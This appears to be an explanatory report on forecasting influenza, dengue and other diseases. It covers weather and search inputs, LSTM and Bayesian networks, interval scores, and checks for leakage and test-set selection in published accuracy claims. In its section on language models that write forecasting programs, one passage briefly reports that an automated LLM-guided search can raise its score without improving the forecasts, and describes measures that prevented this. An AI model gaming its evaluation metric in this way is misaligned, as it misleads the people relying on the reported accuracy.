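Developers often test a model on observed weather and then run it on forecast weather. Suppose a model adds 10 admissions for every degree below the usual temperature, and a week forecast to be at the usual temperature turns out 6°C colder. In a test on past data, the model adds 60 admissions for that week, but in live use it would have added none. To avoid this, developers can save weather forecasts as meteorologists issue them and test on those, just as they should save official counts as first reported. It is simpler to use measured weather up to the day of the forecast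 and the average for each date after that. In the US influenza study, this combination had smaller errors on average than using measured humidity throughout.

Averaging weather over a large area can hide the conditions where people live. Mean temperatures in the four Colombian cities are about 22°C in Medellín, 25°C in Cali, 26°C in Leticia and 28°C in Cúcuta. Their average of 25°C is right for Cali but 3°C too high for Medellín and 3°C too low for Cúcuta. This matters because the models often used temperature in the two cooler cities and rarely in the two hotter ones, where it may always be warm enough for mosquitoes. Developers can train a separate model for each city or weight each weather station by the number of people who live near it.

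Averaging weather data over an area does less harm when the whole area has the same season. In *Development and validation of influenza forecasting for 64 temperate and tropical countries*, even the mean humidity of a whole country improved influenza forecasts in temperate regions. Din, Woldegerima and Wu (2026), in *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era*, used one Toronto weather station for all of Ontario. That is reasonable for influenza, since most people in the province live in the south, but it would be risky for a disease spread by mosquitoes.

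A relation learned in one climate can also reverse in another. *The Role of Temperature and Humidity on Seasonal Influenza in Tropical Areas* found that influenza increased in Guatemala's relatively cool highlands as humidity fell. In El Salvador and Panama, which are hotter and more humid, it increased as humidity rose, perhaps because uncomfortable weather kept people indoors together. The US humidity formula would predict the least transmission in El Salvador and Panama during the weeks when influenza was increasing.

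The same can happen in one place during a record heatwave. Many networks rescale each input so that the lowest training value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the training temperatures ran from 5°C to 30°C, a week at 35°C becomes 1.2, and the training data has no examples of what follows a week that hot. A program can easily flag such weeks, and the agency can then rely on a version of the model that doesn't use weather data.

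### Where weather helps most

Weather data are most likely to improve dengue forecasts made three to six months ahead. Recent case counts predict the next month well but the next season poorly, whereas ocean temperatures change slowly and affect rain and heat over land for months. In the Colombian models, past cases accounted for 56% of the total importance of the inputs one month ahead but 13% at six months, while the share of the main ocean-temperature measure rose from 9% to 25%.

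Climate data were also more useful in cities and months that usually had little dengue, where past cases provided less information. Much of the benefit came from avoiding false forecasts of epidemics that the case-only models had made for quiet months. An agency that must decide months ahead where to send insecticide and staff could use forecasts of quiet months, even if the predicted number of cases is imprecise.

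For influenza forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the latest count and the date already provide most of the information that weather data could add. Weather data are most likely to help before the peak. In the study of 64 countries, humidity improved forecasts for temperate regions before the peak but made no difference afterwards, probably because the epidemic was by then declining as fewer people remained susceptible.

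## Building the neural model and estimating its uncertainty

After obtaining usable official counts and checking the outside signals, a developer builds a model that produces an estimate and a range around it. The main obstacle is that the record contains very few epidemics to learn from.

### Turning a record into training examples

A network learns from examples that each pair an input with an outcome. Suppose a developer has weekly influenza-like illness (ILI) rates, search shares and temperatures. The first example could use all three series from weeks 1 to 4 as input (twelve numbers) and the ILI rates of weeks 5 to 8 as the outcome. The second would use weeks 2 to 5 as input and weeks 6 to 9 as the outcome, and so on to the end of the record.

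The inputs have to match the data a forecaster would have had on the day. In *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023) assumed that US influenza-like illness (ILI) rates arrive two weeks late and search data almost immediately. Their basic networks used 56 days of each, with the search data ending 14 days later than the ILI rates. The forecast horizon starts at the last official rate, so a forecast "14 days ahead" estimates today's rate, and one "28 days ahead" reaches only two weeks into the future.

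Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A common choice is the mean squared error:

loss = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (actual rate − predicted rate)²

where N is the number of predictions. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this loss.

The model should be trained only on data from before the period it is tested on. For each test season, Morris and colleagues trained on data from 2004 up to the August before it. They chose settings such as network size using the five seasons before the first test season, then kept them fixed. Any rescaling should use only the training data, so that the scaled values don't contain information about a later peak, as Google Trends' values can.

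### How an LSTM updates its memory

From each step of the input window to the next, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries forward a memory cell C and a hidden state h, which is also its output. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, control what happens to the memory. Morris (2024), in *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, gives the standard equations:

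| Part | Equation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f) | Share of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i) | Share of the new information to add |
| Candidate | C̃ₜ = tanh(W_C·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_C) | The new information |
| Memory cell | Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ | Updated memory |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o·[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o) | Share of the memory to pass on |
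| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(Cₜ) | Output of this step |

Here xₜ is the data for step t, and the W and b terms are the weights and constants set in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose a cell's memory is 0.5 when a week of rising ILI rates and searches comes in. If the weighted sums for the forget gate, input gate, candidate and output gate are 2.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.85, the activation functions (tanh for the candidate, sigmoid for the gates) turn them into 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70. The new memory is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.93, and the output is 0.70 × tanh(0.93) = 0.51. The cell keeps 90% of its old memory and adds 0.48 from the new week. If the forget gate were 0.10, the new memory would be only 0.53, nearly all of it from the latest week.

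The addition in the fourth row lets an LSTM with a forget gate near 1 pass training corrections back through the series almost intact. Older recurrent networks apply the same weights to their whole memory at every step, so the correction can shrink or grow each time. Over 56 daily steps, a factor of 0.9 per step leaves 0.3% of the correction, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 200. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Morris and colleagues used for the United States, works like the LSTM but merges the memory and the output, so it has fewer weights.

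### Graph networks, transformers and diffusion models

Graph networks add geography by treating places as linked points and passing information along the links, so a rise in illness in one region can change the forecast for another. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph network for ILI that learns from the data how strongly to link each pair of places.

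Transformers compare all parts of the input window with one another directly instead of reading it step by step. This makes it easier to use data from a similar stage of an earlier winter.

Diffusion models generate whole seasons. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, treat a US influenza season as an image, with weeks along one side, states along the other, and brightness showing hospital admissions. They add random noise to past seasons and train a network to remove it. To forecast, their program, Influpaint, keeps the observed weeks fixed and fills in the rest of the image from noise. It does this 512 times. After a midwinter dip, admissions may keep falling in some of the generated seasons and rise again in others. A single central estimate with a range around it would hide this split.

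### Ten years of data, ten epidemics

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 40 epidemic datasets for testing forecasting models. One covers US influenza from October 2010 to September 2020, with 521 weekly values for each place but only ten flu seasons. By comparison, an LSTM layer with 64 cells and 10 inputs has 4 × 64 × (64 + 10 + 1) = 19,200 parameters.

A network with so many weights can overfit, reproducing even the accidental features of the winters it was trained on. If most of those winters peaked in February, the network may predict a February peak and do badly in a year like 2025–26, when US admissions peaked in the last week of December. When a network overfits, its error on the training data usually keeps falling while its error on validation data starts to rise. Developers can stop training at that point, use a smaller network or penalise large weights. But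 the validation data may cover only one or two winters, which is little to base these choices on.

Many published models have even less data. *The prediction of influenza-like illness using national influenza surveillance data* describes an LSTM for northern and southern China that used Baidu searches and weekly ILI rates from 2018 to 2021. That is about 200 weeks, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted half of them.

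Finer time steps don't solve the problem. Morris and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the weekly US rates to get daily values, which gave them seven times as many data points but no more winters. This may also have leaked a little future information into the forecasts, because if they drew the curve through the whole record at once, its shape just before a forecast date depends slightly on the following week's rate.

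Pooling regions is more useful. Jafari and colleagues trained on ten US regions with about 1,000 weeks each. The extra series help a network distinguish chance events in one region from general patterns, but they are far from independent because the regions share the same viruses and winters. Lemaitre and Lessler found an average correlation of 0.83 between states' weekly admissions in two recent seasons, so data from fifty states in one winter are much less informative than data from fifty winters.

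Simulated epidemics can supply variety that the training data lack. Lemaitre and Lessler had 20 training samples from surveillance and 1,240 from epidemic simulations. They compared four mixtures of these samples over two seasons using the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better.

| Training data | Total WIS | Compared with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 30% real, 70% simulated | 647,816 | – |
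| 70% real, 30% simulated | 704,939 | 9% worse |
| Real only | 707,704 | 9% worse |
| Simulated only | 724,125 | 12% worse |

Training on 20 real samples alone worked better than training on 1,240 simulated ones. The simulations helped only when mixed with real data, which the researchers repeated many times to make up 30% of the mixture. They chose the best mixture using the same two seasons on which they report results, so its advantage may be somewhat exaggerated.

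In pretraining, the extra data come from other series. A developer first trains a network on these, then either adjusts it to influenza or uses it as it is. Jafari and colleagues tried pretraining on influenza hospital admissions, COVID-19 deaths, road traffic and a general collection of about 100,000 series. It helped most with forecasts three and four weeks ahead, especially when the other series behaved like influenza. The larger benefit at longer range makes sense, because recent values are already a good guide to next week, while a forecast a month ahead depends more on how epidemics usually develop.

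Equations for how infections spread can also compensate for some of the missing data. Morris built networks around such equations. Without search data, these networks had 16% higher skill (a score explained below) than an ordinary recurrent network that also lacked it, but they did not beat the best network that used search data.

### Noise in the data and gaps in knowledge

A forecast of 3% for next week's ILI rate can be wrong for two reasons. The rate is noisy, since it depends on which patients happen to visit which clinics. This data uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model, and it is larger in winter than in summer. The model may also be wrong. Many sets of weights fit ten winters of training data about equally well but give different forecasts for an unusual eleventh winter. More data reduces this model uncertainty, and it should be large when the inputs are unlike any in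 the training data.

To estimate data uncertainty, a developer gives the network two outputs, a central estimate ŷ and a standard deviation s, and trains it on the negative log-likelihood. For an actual rate y, this loss is

(y − ŷ)² ÷ (2s²) + ½ × ln(2πs²)

The first term is large when the error is large compared with s, and the second grows with s. If the estimate is off by 1 percentage point, the loss is 2.23 with s = 0.5, 1.42 with s = 1 and 2.07 with s = 3. The loss is lowest when s matches the typical size of the network's errors, so the network can learn s even though nobody has measured the true uncertainty.

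Bayesian layers estimate model uncertainty. Each weight in such a layer is a bell curve with its own mean and spread rather than a single number. Exact calculation of these curves is impossible for a realistic network, so training maximises a substitute:

average log-likelihood of the data − distance between the trained curves and the starting curves

The first part rewards a good fit. The second keeps the curves wide unless the data justify narrowing them, and without it they would shrink to single numbers. To make a forecast, the program draws a set of weights from the curves, runs the network, and repeats this many times. It then combines the results:

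total variance = variance of the central estimates + average of the s² values

Suppose three draws give estimates of 3.0%, 3.4% and 3.8%, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The variance of the estimates is 0.107, and the squared standard deviations average 0.167. These sum to a total variance of 0.273, which gives a standard deviation of 0.52 and a 95% prediction interval from about 2.4% to 4.4%. Using only the noise variance of 0.167 would have given an interval from 2.6% to 4.2%.

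In *Estimating the Uncertainty of Neural Network Forecasts for Influenza Prevalence*, Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on English data. An LSTM that combined both kinds of uncertainty gave the best forecasts and intervals more than seven days ahead. They considered 14 years of daily data small for a neural network. A popular shortcut is dropout, in which random parts of the network are switched off to see how much the forecasts vary. Critics object that an estimate of model uncertainty should narrow as the training data grow, but dropout's intervals do not.

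### A Bayesian network for US influenza

Morris and colleagues started their US study with 20,856 health-related Google queries. They scored each query on its correlation with ILI over the previous five seasons and its closeness in meaning to influenza, then kept between 20 and 150. The second criterion helps exclude queries such as "high school basketball", which match influenza only in their timing.

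The paper's best design, the iterative recurrent neural network (IRNN), works forward one day at a time. It first reads 56 days of ILI rates and search data. For the next 14 days it has only search data, so it estimates each day's ILI rate and uses that estimate as input for the following day. After that it has neither, and it predicts both from its own previous predictions.

Over the four seasons from 2015/16 to 2018/19, they compared their networks with Dante, a leading statistical model that uses official rates from the country's states and regions. They used the IRNN at every horizon except 7 days, where a simpler recurrent network had done better. The abstract reports a 10.3% lower mean absolute error and a 17.1% higher skill, a score based on the probability a forecast gave to values near the outcome. The table shows average absolute errors in percentage points. In the like-for-like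 comparison, both models trained on all other seasons, including later ones, and the network used no search data newer than the last official rate. The last column gives the network's errors when it was run as an agency could have run it, with recent search data and training only on past seasons.

| Days after last official rate | Dante | Network, like for like | Network, recent searches and past seasons only |
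|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 21 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 28 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The abstract's figures are the like-for-like averages for 14, 21 and 28 days. Including the simpler network's 7-day forecasts, which had larger errors than Dante's, reduces the improvements to 4.97% for error and 11.93% for skill. At 28 days, the network had almost no advantage in average error. Dante had access to data from later seasons in all these comparisons because Morris and colleagues could not get it to work well without that data.

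The network's advantage also varied by season. In the like-for-like test, it had smaller errors than Dante at every horizon except 7 days in 2015/16, when the epidemic took an unusual course, and at every horizon in 2017/18, which was hard for all the models. Dante did better at every horizon in 2016/17 and at three of four in 2018/19. Morris and colleagues suggest that search data help most when a season departs from past patterns. That is plausible, but four seasons are too few to establish it.

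They also ran the IRNN without searches, a comparison that many studies of outside signals omit. The version with searches was consistently more accurate and estimated its uncertainty better. The persistence baseline was always worse than at least one of the three network designs tested, though the simplest design's forecasts looked much like the baseline's. These tests used revised ILI rates and assumed a two-week delay, longer than the usual US delay today.

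### Intervals that did not widen

A forecast for four weeks ahead should have a wider interval than one for next week. Morris noticed that the IRNN's intervals hardly widened, and traced the problem to the program drawing a new set of weights for every simulated day. One day's draw might push the forecast up and the next day's push it down, so the differences largely cancelled out.

If uncertainty about the weights adds a standard deviation of 0.1 per day, drawing new weights every day gives a total standard deviation of 0.1 × √28 = 0.53 after 28 days. Using one draw for the whole forecast gives 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, because weights that make the forecast too low on the first day keep making it too low.

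Morris changed the program to draw the weights once per forecast and made every layer Bayesian. The model uncertainty then stayed level for the 14 days covered by searches and grew steadily afterwards, from about 0.4 to 0.95 percentage points, while the data uncertainty stayed between about 0.08 and 0.15. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the model rather than from noise in the rates. Calibration improved, with an average gap between stated and actual coverage of 0.06, compared with 0.07 for the original and 0.09 for Dante. The average error rose by about 8%, but skill was unchanged. For a hospital planning for the upper end of the range, the better calibration is probably worth the larger error.

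A model with very accurate central estimates can also be overconfident. Influpaint ranked first of 36 models on total WIS in the 2024–25 FluSight season, yet its 50% intervals contained only 14.8% of outcomes.

### Neural networks against simpler models in 2026

Panja and colleagues ran 15 models on their 40 datasets, which cover COVID-19, influenza, dengue and five other diseases. Two large pretrained networks, TimesFM and Chronos-2, had the lowest typical errors at every forecast horizon, without any training on the disease they were forecasting. Decision-tree methods and a simple linear model were nearly as accurate for short-range forecasts and often beat LSTMs and transformers trained from scratch. Decision trees also beat an LSTM in Hong and Baker's comparison for respiratory syncytial virus.

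The ranking depended on the disease. Pretrained models did best on COVID-19 and influenza, while older methods did better on dengue and other diseases with irregular outbreaks, and sometimes on short records with many zeros. Panja and colleagues used default settings throughout, so a carefully tuned LSTM might do better. They did not test prediction intervals, and their shortest forecasts for weekly data covered four weeks. The datasets were public, so the pretrained models may have been trained on some of the outcomes.

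*Chronos-2* (2026) includes a harder test, against the ensemble of RespiCast, Europe's forecast hub for respiratory infections. Over 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026 in 31 countries, the pretrained model did about as well as the ensemble one week ahead and better at longer horizons. Forecasting all the countries together improved its results further. But the model made its forecasts retrospectively, while the ensemble's teams made theirs in real time, so it had an advantage if it received data that had since been revised.

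Jafari and colleagues compared 17 neural models' forecasts of US regional ILI one to four weeks ahead, using the data as they stood on each forecast date. Their own model, which combines several pretrained networks, did best. Models built on language models did worse than those designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues argue that turning a series into word-like units loses information about its level and slope, and that earlier claims of success relied on the unrealistic test of forecasting a single national series 24 to 60 weeks ahead. Their comparison leaves out simple statistical models, so it can't show whether any of the 17 was worth the extra effort.

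In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model and compared it with statistical methods, decision trees and an LSTM on 111 forecasting tasks. The tasks used monthly counts, which are too coarse to show whether such a model can help an agency forecast next week's figures.

An LSTM trained from scratch is now hard to justify as the first choice for an agency with ten years of weekly counts. A pretrained network takes less work to set up, and decision trees are a strong baseline that takes little computing. An LSTM or GRU is still reasonable for combining many outside signals, as Morris and colleagues did, provided it outperforms both the pretrained network and the decision trees.

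### Language models that write the forecasting program

A language model can also write a forecasting program instead of making the forecasts itself. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for this, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A developer supplies the data, a description of the task and a score to improve, such as the WIS. The language model writes a program, ERA runs it on past weeks, and the language model uses the score and any error messages to write a new version.

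Always rewriting the latest version can lead to a dead end, so ERA keeps every version and can return to any of them. It next rewrites the one with the highest value of

r + c × (1 ÷ N) × √V ÷ (1 + v)

Here r is a score based on the program's rank among all N programs so far, v is one plus the number of programs descended from it, V is the sum of all the v values, and c is a constant that Aygün and colleagues set to 1. With 100 programs and V = 400, the second part is 0.10 for a program with no descendants and 0.005 for one with 38. ERA therefore picks the program with no descendants unless the other's r is at least 0.095 higher.

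This search can find better programs than repeated guessing. On an influenza forecasting task, 128 steps of search with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a WIS of 72.7 (lower is better), while the best of 1,000 separate attempts scored 92.4. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search scored 84.6 and the best separate attempt 85.0, a negligible difference. These scores come from the validation data that guided the search, so they measure how well the search optimises rather than how well the programs forecast.

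ERA can also combine methods. Aygün and colleagues had a language model summarise the principles of two existing COVID-19 models, then prompted ERA to build a hybrid. Of 26 hybrids, 11 scored better than both original models, though over only three forecast dates. The successful hybrids often combined a simple average for the time of year with a model of recent trends. In a broader retrospective test, which has since been disputed, ERA's forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the US hub's ensemble.

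The shortage of data makes this kind of search risky. For COVID-19, ERA chose its programs by their scores on the preceding six weeks. With hundreds of programs scored on only six weeks of data, the top score may be partly due to luck, just as one of Johansson and colleagues' 39 dengue models could look good by chance.

A search can also find ways to raise the score without improving the forecasts. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. On that scale, forecasting 120 admissions instead of 100 counts as much as forecasting 12,000 instead of 10,000, so a program can't get the best score by fitting only the largest states. They also used an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to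 implement. Their combined models matched or beat the US hubs' ensembles in live forecasting in 2025–26.

*NeoResearch* (2026) describes a similar system that keeps notes on which designs worked and uses them in later tasks. The models it produces are small and run without the language model, so an agency could use one every week at little cost.

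## Checking a published accuracy claim

A 24% improvement reported in a paper is a comparison of two error scores on one stretch of past data. Even if the arithmetic is right, the figure can be a poor guide to how the model would do next winter. The methods section usually has enough detail to judge whether it is. Seven checks cover most of the problems. The first two are for information leakage, which occurs when a test uses information that a forecaster would not have had when the prediction was due.

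### Testing in time order

Suppose a developer sets aside random weeks for testing. The model has to estimate the ILI rate for week 101 after training on data that include 3.0% for week 100 and 3.6% for week 102. A guess halfway between them will be close, but in live use nobody has the figure for week 102. A fair test uses earlier weeks for training and later ones for testing.

A single split into an early and a late part still tests only one version of the model, which gets older as the test goes on. A rolling test is closer to how an agency would work. In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) retrained every model from scratch every eight time steps, using the latest 100 observations, and then scored the forecasts it made on the next eight dates.

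*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that later data can also enter training when a developer smooths or rescales the whole record at once. It allows training on later data in one case, when the series is short and the model fits it adequately using only the series' own past values. That exception doesn't obviously cover a network that also uses searches or tweets.

Pretrained networks make this check harder, because someone else chose their training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traced the datasets behind 22 such models and found cases where one model's training data were another's test data. Test data can also leak indirectly. For example, training a network on French COVID-19 admissions for January 2022 gives it some information about Belgian admissions in the same month.

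A language model may predict an epidemic accurately only because its training data covered it. To limit this, *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) withheld calendar dates and described the virus in general terms, then tried prompts that hid more and prompts that named COVID-19, France and the week. It is simpler to test the model on a period that begins after its training data end.

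### Using the data as first reported

Final counts include reports that had not arrived when the forecast was due. A paper that gives one download date for a whole season of official data has almost certainly used final counts. For some series, archives make it possible to test a model on the counts available when each forecast was due. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, for example, describes a database with an "as of" function, which returns the figures as they stood on a chosen date.

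Using official rates as first published or as later revised can change a study's conclusion. Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, estimated the current US ILI rate from the three latest official rates, with and without a count of tweets reporting an infection. With the official rates as first published, adding the tweets reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.19 percentage points, or by 29.6%. With the final rates, it reduced the error by only 6.09%, because those rates included late reports that already supplied much of the information the tweets could add.

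Here the leak made an outside signal look less useful than it was. A leak has the opposite effect if a new model receives final figures and its competitor receives only the first ones. One weakness of the result from Paul and colleagues is that they had three seasons and trained the model for each on the other two, so the first season's estimates drew on later years.

### A baseline with the same chances

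Lyu and colleagues compared 11 models that share information between neighbouring regions with three simpler methods that treat each region separately. They used ten COVID-19 datasets and one influenza dataset. Most of the information-sharing models did worse than repeating the last observed value when forecasting one day to a month ahead. This held even during outbreaks, when repeating the last value works least well. The models often predicted too small a rise or missed it altogether.

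A training window of 100 observations is short for a neural network, so an agency with a longer record might get better results. Even so, a paper's accuracy claim is hard to judge without a comparison to the persistence baseline, which many elaborate models can't beat.

The baseline should also receive the same data updates as the model. If the network receives new data every day while the statistical method makes all its forecasts from data available in March, the comparison mostly measures the value of fresh data. Paul and colleagues recommended a simple regression on recent official rates as the standard baseline, and forecasts from their Twitter counts alone were less accurate than that regression.

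### No selection on the test set

A developer who tries many versions of a model and reports the ones with the lowest test error has used the test data to build the model. Suppose 112 versions are equally good, each with a true error of 100, and chance moves each measured error up or down by about 5. The lowest of the 112 will be around 87, and the ten lowest will average around 91. The developer could then report a 9% improvement that won't appear on new data.

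The calculation assumes that the versions' chance errors are independent. In practice, versions trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. The developer can easily avoid it by using the validation data to pick a version and then reporting that version's test error, whatever it is.

Selection can also happen earlier, when a developer uses the full record to choose which diseases, inputs or delays to study. This is harder to spot because the final test may look sound.

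### More than one season

Influenza seasons differ in their timing, size and dominant virus, so a model may do well in one of them by luck. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that models' performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently best. In Morris and colleagues' like-for-like test, the network clearly outperformed the statistical model in some winters and did worse in others.

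Testing in many states does not make up for this, because they all share the same winter.

### Calibration and the weighted interval score

Forecast hubs judge prediction intervals with the weighted interval score (WIS), explained by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It starts with a score for each prediction interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then

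interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, so each unit outside costs 4. For a 90% interval α is 0.1 and each unit costs 20. The WIS combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α ÷ 2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½)

where y is the outcome. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the data. The US COVID-19 hub uses 11 intervals, but two are enough to show how it works.

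Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 100 hospital admissions, and the actual number is 160. The cautious one gave a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 90% interval of 60 to 150. The confident one gave a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 90% interval of 85 to 115.

| Part of the score | Cautious forecast | Confident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | ½ × 60 = 30 | ½ × 60 = 30 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 40) = 50 | 0.25 × (10 + 4 × 55) = 57.5 |
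| 90% interval | 0.05 × (90 + 20 × 10) = 14.5 | 0.05 × (30 + 20 × 45) = 46.5 |
| Sum | 94.5 | 134 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 37.8 | 53.6 |

Both medians were 60 too low, but the confident forecast scores much worse, mainly because of its 90% interval. A forecast of 100 with no range would have scored 60, its absolute error.

The score penalizes false confidence more heavily than width. Each extra admission in the width of the 90% interval adds 0.05 to the sum, while each admission by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 0.05 × 20 = 1. Raising the upper end by one therefore improves the expected score if the outcome lies above it more than 5% of the time, which is how often an outcome should lie above a 90% interval. Statisticians call such a score proper because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

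Narrow intervals score better when they are right. With 102 admissions instead of 160, the confident forecast would have scored 2.0 and the cautious one 6.2. The confident forecast is therefore better by 4.2 at 102 admissions and worse by 15.8 at 160. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow intervals would need to be right more than 79% of the time to score better on average.

The choice of score can change how forecasts rank. The logarithmic score, which CDC's FluSight challenge used in earlier years, depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The forecast centred on 60 has the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast centred on 80 has the better WIS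 (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its range came closer to 190. It was also more useful for planning hospital beds, with a pessimistic scenario of 128 beds instead of 118.

Relative WIS divides one model's average WIS by another's, so 0.89 means an 11% lower score. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting with wastewater data, describes the usual method for many models, which is to compare them in pairs and take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. A model with ratios of 0.8 and 0.5 against two others gets √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. An average WIS gives most weight to places with large counts, so a model can score well overall but forecast poorly for small states.

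Because the WIS mixes accuracy with calibration, a paper should also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals. If the 90% intervals for 50 states contain 35 of the outcomes, coverage is 70%. In a single week that may be bad luck, since one unexpected surge can push many states outside their intervals at once. If coverage stays near 70% all season, the model's intervals are too narrow.

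### Removing the outside signals

The last check is to run the same model on the same dates without its searches, posts or weather data.

Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, tested whether adding nowcasts from internet data improved an influenza model that was already good, and they allowed for revisions to the official data. The nowcasts improved every kind of forecast they considered. The gain was largest for forecasts of the next few weeks and fairly small for the timing and height of the season's peak, so an agency mainly interested in the peak would get little from the nowcasts.

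In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested five signals, including insurance claims, symptom surveys and Google searches. Each improved a model based on past cases. The result for searches is less secure because they had only final values for that signal.

Whether internet data improve a forecast can depend on the source, even over the same weeks. When Paul and colleagues added Google Flu Trends, instead of tweets, to the official rates, the error fell in only one of three seasons and rose by half in 2012/13. A general claim that internet data help forecasting is therefore of little use to an agency deciding whether to pay for a particular source.

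### The Korean study of searches, tweets and weather

Chae and colleagues forecast chickenpox, scarlet fever and malaria in South Korea using only Naver searches, tweets, temperature and humidity from seven days earlier, without past case counts. They tested their models on the last 114 of 569 days. The table shows root mean squared errors in cases per day.

| Disease | ARIMA | Ten best plain networks | Ten best LSTMs |
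|---|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox | 96.4 | 72.8 (24% lower) | 78.3 (19% lower) |
| Scarlet fever | 44.9 | 34.4 (23% lower) | 36.8 (18% lower) |

The method failed for malaria, which averaged 1.65 cases a day in Korea, most of them in summer, with no cases on at least half of the days. The networks' errors were about the same as those of a simple linear regression, and Chae and colleagues describe the best LSTM as apparently unable to make predictions. This contradicts their conclusion that both networks did much better than regression and ARIMA for all three diseases.

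The chickenpox gains have a different problem, which is that Chae and colleagues used the test data to select the networks. They tried seven training methods, four activation functions (the fixed curves inside each unit) and four lengths of training, which makes 112 configurations of each network. The "ten best" are those with the lowest error on the test data. An agency choosing a network in April 2017 could not have known which ten these would be. Chae and colleagues could have used their validation data to choose a configuration instead. Because they did not publish the errors of the other configurations, it is impossible to calculate how much the selection exaggerated the gains.

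The test data probably influenced earlier choices as well. Chae and colleagues used linear regression to select the diseases, the inputs and the seven-day delay, and dropped any disease for which the regression fitted poorly. Their regression for chickenpox has four inputs, an R² of 0.4077 and an F statistic of 97.07. These are linked by

F = (R² ÷ 4) ÷ ((1 − R²) ÷ (n − 5))

where n is the number of days. An F of 97.07 requires n = 569, the entire record. With the 455 days meant for fitting the regression, F would have been about 77. This is an inference from the published numbers, but the scarlet fever figures lead to the same n.

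The ARIMA forecasts were also suspiciously poor. Chae and colleagues describe them as a repeating cycle with a slight upward trend that could not follow the actual cases. A seven-day ARIMA model that receives each new count normally adjusts when cases rise or fall. The repeating cycle suggests that the program made one long forecast for all 114 days, while the networks received new search and weather data every day. If so, ARIMA was forecasting up to 16 weeks ahead and the networks one week. Chae and colleagues don't describe the procedure in enough detail to settle this.

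A persistence baseline that repeats the count from seven days earlier would have been easy to add. It captures the recent level and, because it matches the day of the week, the weekly pattern of clinic visits. It might have beaten the networks, which had no access to recent cases. Without it, the 24% shows only that the selected networks did better than a weak baseline.

Chae and colleagues divided each search series by its highest value in the study period. A value from early 2016 therefore depends on a maximum that may have come in 2017, which is a form of leakage. The leakage probably did little harm, because dividing a series by one number doesn't change its shape and a network can adjust its weights to the scale. But in live use, the developer would have to decide what to do when searches exceeded the earlier maximum.

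Tweets were not statistically significant for any of the three diseases. Scarlet fever appeared in an average of 0.27 tweets a day, hardly enough to track the disease. Chae and colleagues kept the tweets because the regressions fitted slightly better with them, but did not run the networks without tweets. They also did not compare a network using past cases alone with one that also had searches, so the study can't show what any outside data would add to official counts.

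If the data were split in calendar order, as the published graphs suggest, the 114 test days run from 7 April to 29 July 2017 and include no winter. Training ended in mid-December 2016, so the training data covered each of the test months only once. Chae and colleagues concluded that the LSTM is more accurate when a disease is spreading, but for chickenpox this conclusion rests largely on one steep rise lasting about ten days. They gave no prediction intervals, so calibration can't be checked.

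The researchers acknowledge three limits: the short period, the use of national averages and the narrow range of network settings. Testing more settings would make the selection problem worse unless they also stopped choosing networks by test error. Mendes and colleagues repeated the reported gains in their 2025 review and noted the short period and narrow range of settings, but not that the best networks had been picked on the test data.

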